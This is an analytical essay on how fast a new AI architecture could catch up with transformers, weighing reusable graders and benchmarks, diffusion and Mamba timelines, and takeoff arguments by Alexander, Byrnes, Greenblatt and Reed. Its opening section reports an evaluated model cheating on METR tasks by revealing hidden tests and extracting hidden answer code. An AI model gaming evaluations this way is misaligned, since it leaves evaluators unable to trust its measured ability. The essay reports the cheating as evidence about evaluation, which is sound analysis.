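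Cheating has had an even larger effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model can complete half the time. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's and got three answers:

| How METR counted attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
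| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Sol revealed the hidden tests in one task and, in another, extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

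A model with a new architecture could cause the same confusion if it found loopholes of its own. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's written reasoning, which can help an evaluator work out what a model was trying to do. A model that reasons internally would leave less evidence, so its behavior could be harder to investigate.

These problems matter less while a new architecture is catching up. If it went from 20% to 70% on a mostly sound benchmark, under the same conditions as its rivals, it would clearly have become more capable. To show that it had overtaken them, its developers would need measures that still have room for improvement, such as cost, success on unsolved problems or the number of actions a task takes. ARC Prize already counts actions on ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and a better model could lower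 the count further even though the score is already near its maximum.

### Recognising a better architecture

Even an imperfect benchmark helps outsiders notice a promising design, because they can compare its results with published scores for existing models. A small team can show what its model can do without first persuading an investor or a large company that its theory is right. ARC Prize lists entries from public competitions that strictly limit computing power, so a team can get attention without training a frontier model.

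LLaDA, a diffusion model, is the clearest case of a new way of generating text gaining this kind of support. Researchers at Renmin University of China helped develop the original model, which was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its base version averaged 51.1 on the eight benchmarks in Nie and colleagues' comparison, far behind Qwen2.5 7B's 63.3. For iLLaDA, the Renmin researchers worked with ByteDance's AI research team, Seed. They increased the training data to 12 trillion tokens, and the average rose to 63.9. Anyone could see from these scores that diffusion models trained from scratch were catching up with a transformer of similar size.

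The case is some evidence that benchmark scores attracted the support, but not proof. Nie and colleagues don't explain why ByteDance became involved, and the lead author was an intern there at the time. They changed the network and the training schedule as well as the amount of data, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement.

After instruction training, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 on seven benchmarks and Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1. The iLLaDA team attributes most of the gap to Qwen's reinforcement learning, which iLLaDA hadn't had. If that is right, these scores understated what the new architecture could do, and an investor who looked only at them might have passed it over.

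Public attention also depends on benchmark scores being published. A frontier laboratory can run the same benchmarks in private, so it could recognise a better architecture and start scaling it up long before outsiders saw a score.

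## How much time the inherited tools would save

A laboratory that has recognised a promising architecture still has to turn it into a model that people would choose over a transformer. Existing environments, graders and benchmarks can shorten that work only if the laboratory would otherwise have had to wait for them.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the path from a first convincing experiment to the frontier takes 24 months if the laboratory builds everything itself, and that each job starts only when the previous one ends. Suppose also that 30% of the time goes on tasks and graders, and that existing tools can replace 70% of that part. Reuse then saves

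24 × 0.30 × 0.70 ≈ 5 months

and the path shortens to 19 months. All three inputs are invented to show how the calculation works, and the answer changes a great deal with the last two.

| Share of the time spent on tasks and graders | Half reusable | 70% reusable | 90% reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 5.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 8.4 months | 10.8 months |

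Laboratories rarely do one job at a time, though. One team can build environments while another looks for a stable training recipe, meaning an update method and settings with which the model keeps improving instead of collapsing. If the tools would take G months to build, the recipe takes R months, and a share r of the tools is reusable, the saving is

max(G, R) − max((1 − r) · G, R)

In the example, G is 7.2 months. If the recipe takes 10 months, the laboratory waits 10 months with or without the old tools, so reuse saves no time. If the recipe takes 5 months, reuse saves 2.2 months by cutting the wait from 7.2 months to 5. Even in the first case, reuse would save money and could free engineers to work on the recipe, but extra people don't always speed up research.

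### What evidence would fix the numbers

The 24-month figure is the hardest to estimate, because doing so requires a dated record of an architecture that went from a small experiment to the frontier. The transformer did so, but it had no earlier generation of language-model tools to inherit. Diffusion models and Mamba hybrids could inherit such tools, and their histories give some idea of the delays.

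Spending is a poor guide to the 30%, because a laboratory might pay a great deal for environments that arrive well before anyone needs them. A project log of what held up each training run would be a much better guide, and would also show which jobs ran in parallel.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives a reason to expect a large share, arguing that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress in AI is really progress in data. The main exceptions it names are the switch to reinforcement learning with checkers and the discovery of how to do mid-training (a phase on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning), and it says both depend heavily on datasets. If that is right, tasks and data account for much of the improvement in recent models. That doesn't mean they took up the same share of the development time, because hundreds of contractors can write tasks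 at once, whereas experiments on a training recipe often have to run one after another.

The 70% figure could be based on a record of the hours engineers spend adapting each tool, compared with the hours it took to build. DARE kept the graders and benchmark suite and replaced the code for generation and log-probabilities, but a count of components doesn't measure hours. The figure would also vary by subject. It should be close to 100% for mathematics checkers and much lower for reward models, which a laboratory would do better to retrain.

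### Diffusion models against the frontier

The history of diffusion language models is a rough test of how long the graders delayed development. The models' developers had mathematics problems, coding tests and checkers available from the start.

| Date | Milestone | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch | OpenAI's o1 |
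| April 2025 | d1, one of the first methods for reinforcement learning on LLaDA | OpenAI's o3 |
| December 2025 | LLaDA2.0, with up to 100 billion parameters, converted from transformers | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | LLaDA2.1, with reinforcement learning at 100 billion parameters | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | DARE, a shared framework for training and testing diffusion models | Claude Opus 4.6 |

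LLaDA was well behind the leading models when it appeared. Its paper compared it with Llama 3 8B, a small transformer that Meta had released ten months earlier, while OpenAI and DeepSeek were already releasing large models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. Thirteen months later, LLaDA2.1 applied reinforcement learning to a diffusion model about a seventh of that size.

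The time between diffusion milestones is more informative than the distance from the frontier. Researchers applied reinforcement learning to LLaDA about two months after its release, and did so at 100 billion parameters about two months after LLaDA2.0. In between, they spent most of a year waiting for a public diffusion model of that size to train, and the checkers were ready when it arrived.

This evidence has limits. Publication dates can hide months of earlier work, and the LLaDA2.0 team may have started on reinforcement learning well before December. The first experiments also used mathematics problems and puzzles, which are the easiest tasks to carry over, so they don't show how long a laboratory would need to set up office work or train a suitable reward model. Nor does a first paper mean that the method is reliable. DARE reported collapses in its tests a year later.

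### Mamba and its hybrids

Hybrids needed fewer changes, because they write token by token and can give exact log-probabilities.

| Date | Milestone | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mamba, with up to 2.8 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
| March 2024 | Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid from AI21 Labs | Claude 3 Opus |
| March 2025 | Hunyuan-T1, Tencent's large hybrid, trained to reason by reinforcement learning | OpenAI's o1 |
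| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano, with about 30 billion parameters | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Mamba took 15 months to go from a small research model to Hunyuan-T1, a large hybrid trained to reason. For most of that time, transformers didn't have this kind of training either, at least in public. Hunyuan-T1 came about six months after OpenAI previewed o1, and only two months after DeepSeek published its method for R1.

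The Nemotron models still trailed the frontier. In March 2026, Nemotron 3 Super resolved 60.5% of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so Super was about 13 months behind by this measure. The gap is approximate because the two results come from different harnesses and the benchmark has many faulty tasks. It also reflects NVIDIA's choice to build a fairly small open model, and a transformer of the same size might have scored no better.

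### How much of the delay came from graders?

The results for iLLaDA, the improved version of LLaDA, help separate the effect of scale from the effect of graders. Before instruction training, iLLaDA matched Qwen2.5 7B, a transformer from September 2024, but only in 2026 and with far more training text than the original LLaDA. A diffusion model trained from scratch therefore took at least 15 months to catch up with that transformer in this comparison. Almost none of that delay can have come from graders, because pretraining barely uses them.

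After instruction training, iLLaDA was behind again, and its developers think the main reason was a lack of reinforcement learning. The tasks and checkers for such training already existed, but the developers lacked a dependable way to turn the checkers' scores into weight updates for a diffusion model, or perhaps just the time and money to try.

A lack of funding must also explain some of the delay. University researchers led much of the early work, and they couldn't have paid for a frontier training run even with a perfect method. But Google had the computing power, the graders and the staff. It showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025 and later released DiffusionGemma, but it has kept its main models separate from both. This suggests either that diffusion isn't a better architecture for most purposes or that Google doesn't think the advantage justifies switching.

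At most, these cases show that mathematics and coding checkers have not been the main bottleneck so far. They can't settle how much time the old tools would save, because nobody has trained the same new architecture both with and without them. Neither diffusion nor Mamba has clearly beaten transformers on ability, as opposed to speed and cost, so no laboratory has had a strong reason to hurry. If an architecture offered a large jump in ability, funding delays would probably shrink first, and grader problems that those delays now obscure could become more important.

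### Alexander: the scaling up has already happened

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm as important as the transformer could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks scaling up took most of that time. The industry now owns enormous data centres, so any frontier laboratory willing to bet on the new paradigm could quickly train very large models. If progress with language models stalled, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried the alternatives they already had, after which scaling would resume from where it had stopped.

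He also estimates when such a paradigm might appear, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for t years should last about t more. In one common version, the chance of waiting longer than x further years is

t / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 9 / 12, or 75%, chance that an equally important successor is more than three years away, and a 25% chance that it comes within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to about 16 years ago, a 25% chance corresponds to about five years. He treats these times as upper bounds because the number of researchers is growing. The rule uses no information about what researchers are finding, so it deserves little weight as a forecast, but his argument about the delay after the discovery doesn't depend on it.

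The dates only partly support that argument. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, almost three years after the transformer paper, and released ChatGPT 30 months later. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so the industry had a very large transformer for nearly half of the five years before it had a popular assistant. During those 30 months OpenAI improved the pretraining data and worked out how to fine-tune the model on demonstrations and train it with a reward model. Developers of a new architecture would start with that knowledge as well as the data centres. This strengthens Alexander's conclusion, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

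His forecast in effect assumes the tools are ready, since a transition of a few months would be impossible if laboratories had to rebuild their environments first. But on a four-month path, with the same shares as in the first calculation, reuse saves less than one month. Having to search for a stable training recipe would be a bigger threat to his forecast. Researchers have been looking for one for diffusion models since early 2025. A frontier laboratory with far more money might find one faster, but it isn't obvious that it would take only months.

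He also thinks laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still works. If so, they will have less experience with an alternative when they need it. OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer to study new architectures suggests that at least one is preparing earlier.

### Byrnes: a learner that needs very little work

Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a more radical system, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). It falls under degree (c) and would learn from random weights without relying on imitation of human text. He guesses that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to go from being clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence, by which he means a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He puts the calendar time at between zero and two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario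 about language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research.

Byrnes argues mainly from the human brain, one basic design that exists in eight billion copies and has learned farming, chemistry and rocketry without anyone redesigning it for each subject. A person operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves with a few hours' practice. Byrnes expects an AI of this type to do the same, so nobody would have to do separate research to fit it to industrial design or robotics. If so, nobody would have to build a special practice environment for each job either, although the AI would still need something to learn from.

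On this view, inherited tools would save little time. Even if tasks and graders took 30% of the work and 70% of that was reusable, reuse would save about 6 of the 30 person-years, or two and a half months for a team of thirty. Byrnes's argument implies a much smaller share than 30%.

He doesn't expect computing power to slow things down either. He guesses that a single gaming graphics processor would be enough to train such a system to human level, and that researchers using perhaps ten data-centre processors could do it in a couple of weeks. Getting from the first language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 involved building huge data centres and training many experts, and he thinks the next paradigm wouldn't have to repeat either step.

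The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years doesn't include the work of making the system relevant. Byrnes expects that work to be hard, and says the new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. Until then, the system would struggle to attract money because language models could already do whatever it did. The existing tools might save time during this period, but a learner that can't yet read could use few of them.

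The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not how long engineers would need to get from a partial version to a complete one. No artificial system has yet done what Byrnes describes, and he says plainly that his numbers are guesses.

### Greenblatt: weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed this in a reply under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that someone will have a weaker version of a new paradigm before anyone has the complete one. He thinks the weaker version will probably run first on a huge amount of computing power and may work with language models, so that progress partly continues the existing trend. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of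 AI research.

He doesn't think a simple central idea implies quick development. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took many years of research. He also thinks a brain-like learner could use imitation. People learn from relatively little text, but engineers could modify the algorithm and train it on far more. That would give useful results earlier, at a lower level of ability, and so make the transition smoother.

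Byrnes answered that forced imitation might make a learner worse. If Alice didn't understand something Bob said, she would normally ask what he meant, and a module that made her repeat his words would get in the way. He expects a system that includes imitation to end up no better than a language model. His claim of 0 to 30 person-years starts only when the new system does impressive things that language models can't, so such a system wouldn't count against it. Greenblatt replied that it matters whether engineers can use the data in some way, not whether the brain's own algorithm can use it immediately.

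Both men use Go as evidence. Byrnes notes that AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt cites a training run of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which took about 25 hours to go from roughly the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best. But he thinks that run makes progress look faster than it is, and estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Earlier Go programs had also spent many years within the human range. Byrnes regards those programs as the equivalent of today's language models, so he thinks their slow progress is weak evidence about the new paradigm.

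In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) expects a tenfold increase in computing to be worth about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for AI in general, around the level of top experts. His strongly superhuman Go player is 5.5 standard deviations above the skilled one. At 1.2 per tenfold increase, closing that gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing, although nobody knows whether the rate would hold across so large a gap.

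They also disagree about what would slow the new paradigm down. Byrnes can't see why, once it does impressive things, it would need hundreds more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle could be inefficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would have to remove that disadvantage step by step. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of language models' efficiency gains, which come to roughly three- or fourfold a year. At those rates, a 1,000-fold improvement would take five or six years. Byrnes rejects the comparison because he thinks those gains come largely from language models' dependence on data and computing. More computing power, or help from AI researchers, could also shorten the period.

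In another comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 NVIDIA H100 processors, or the equivalent, would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, if no larger group had got there first. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate its own research. He therefore takes abrupt change seriously, but expects change over six months to a few years.

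If Greenblatt is right that new paradigms can be mixed with language models, the existing tools become more useful. An early mixed system could read tasks, learn from demonstrations and earn rewards from checkers. Its scores would also appear on ordinary benchmarks while it was still mediocre, so the tools that sped up its development would also give outsiders more warning. The Mamba hybrids and the conversion of transformers into LLaDA2.0 show that mixing works for degrees (a) and (b). There is no comparable case for a brain-like learner.

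### Reed: the missing signal comes from deployment

Even excellent tools might not take a new architecture very far if *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is right that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at its tests without getting equally good at the work they represent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed is arguing against the idea that AI systems will become superhuman at everything soon after they automate AI research.

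He starts from the claim that AI models get good at what they can practise. The internet holds a vast record of software work, because code is text, but it holds only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes (a Series B is a round of investment in a young company). Training on such text is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Better learning algorithms wouldn't help, because even an extremely efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist.

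Reed argues that simulations can't fill the gap. He notes that even in software, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In business, the right answer depends on what customers will choose, which nobody knows until a product reaches them. Companies would therefore have to deploy AI across the economy, or recreate parts of the economy themselves, to get the signal they need. Reed applies the same argument to systems that keep learning, since automated researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on.

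The most direct objection from readers is that a learning algorithm doesn't need to develop in the world where it will be used. Evolution shaped human learning for problems such as hunting, and people later used it to reach the moon. A laboratory might likewise develop a good learner on artificial problems. Another reader observes that AI companies already get much of their specialised data by hiring experts, without deploying anything. The market for practice environments supports this point, but the point doesn't fully answer Reed, since an expert can write down how to judge a sales plan but can't say what a market will do.

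A commenter on the forum where Reed's essay also appeared points to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise after a long period of training. If ability can improve that suddenly, a limited amount of practice might be enough. The commenter also suggests that companies could deploy AI first in a few easy industries and learn from those. Others say a system could be dangerous without being good at everything, for example if it were far better than people at hacking and persuasion. This last objection doesn't refute Reed's claim about general superintelligence, but it makes the claim less reassuring.

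How much real-world data a system needs is still an open question. Reed's best evidence is that developers of language models build environments to fix one weakness at a time. He cites Mechanize, where each engineer spends about a week on an environment that targets a single failure. But this evidence is about language models, and Byrnes's learner is supposed to differ from them in exactly this respect.

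### Where the positions conflict

None of the four is mainly concerned with benchmarks and graders, so the last column of this table is an inference from their arguments.

| Writer | System in question | What sets the pace | Value of inherited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | A successor to the transformer, trained by a frontier laboratory | Finding the idea, since computing power is ready | High, because a transition of months depends on them |
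| Byrnes | A brain-like learner | Finding the core algorithm | Very low |
| Greenblatt | Any new paradigm, including brain-like ones | Computing power and gradual gains in efficiency | High for early mixtures with language models |
| Reed | Today's models and those that automated researchers would build | Feedback from the real world | High up to the present level, then low |

Alexander and Byrnes both expect a fast transition, Alexander because the supply of computing power is huge and Byrnes because he thinks very little would be needed. Alexander's argument suggests that only a few frontier laboratories could train such a system, while Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could once the method was known. Keeping graders secret would slow a newcomer if Alexander is right about this, but probably not if Byrnes is.

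Byrnes and Greenblatt directly contradict each other on how a brain-like learner would develop. They disagree about whether a partial version would be useful and whether imitation would improve it. A small experiment could address the second question by training a promising non-imitative learner with and without demonstrations, then checking whether the demonstrations helped at first and whether they later held it back.

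Reed also disagrees with Byrnes about whether a general learner needs practice in each field before it becomes good at it. He disagrees less with Alexander, because a new architecture could catch up with transformers within months, as Alexander expects, and then improve slowly because it lacked the signal for further progress.

Byrnes's numbers don't apply to degrees (a) and (b), because hybrids and diffusion language models learn mainly by imitating text, and he doesn't claim that they need only 30 person-years of work. Likewise, the short wait between LLaDA and its first reinforcement learning isn't evidence about a learner that starts without language.

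### Catching up and moving ahead

A new architecture that is still behind can learn from the leading models, using their demonstrations of the tasks and graders that are better than it is. The computing needed to reach an existing level of ability also falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the decline at about 60-fold a year on one reading of its data and 16-fold on another. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, a level that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $5 million a year from now.

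That range is very wide, and the estimate is for AI in general, not for a laboratory changing architecture. How much a new design would benefit from the fall in cost depends on what caused it. If the cause is mostly better data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues, much of the benefit should carry over, because the new model can train on the same text. If the cause is techniques that suit transformers, the laboratory would have to find its own. MIRI's measure concerns levels that someone has already reached, so it doesn't show how fast anyone can go beyond them.

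Competitors also keep improving their models while the new one is catching up. In the first calculation, reuse shortens the laboratory's catch-up time from 24 months to 19, so its competitors have five fewer months to improve. If they are advancing quickly, those five months could determine whether the new model matches theirs at all.

The inherited tools would save time mostly before the new model catches up with existing ones. After that, no stronger model is available to write demonstrations, the best judges may miss errors, and scores on many benchmarks are close to the maximum. Checkers for unsolved mathematics or measurable engineering goals would still work, but the laboratory would need new tasks and, if Reed is right, feedback from real use.

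Byrnes's learner might never go through such a period. It could look unimpressive on every test designed for language models and then overtake those models within a single training run, which Byrnes considers possible. A laboratory that relied on existing benchmarks would get little warning.
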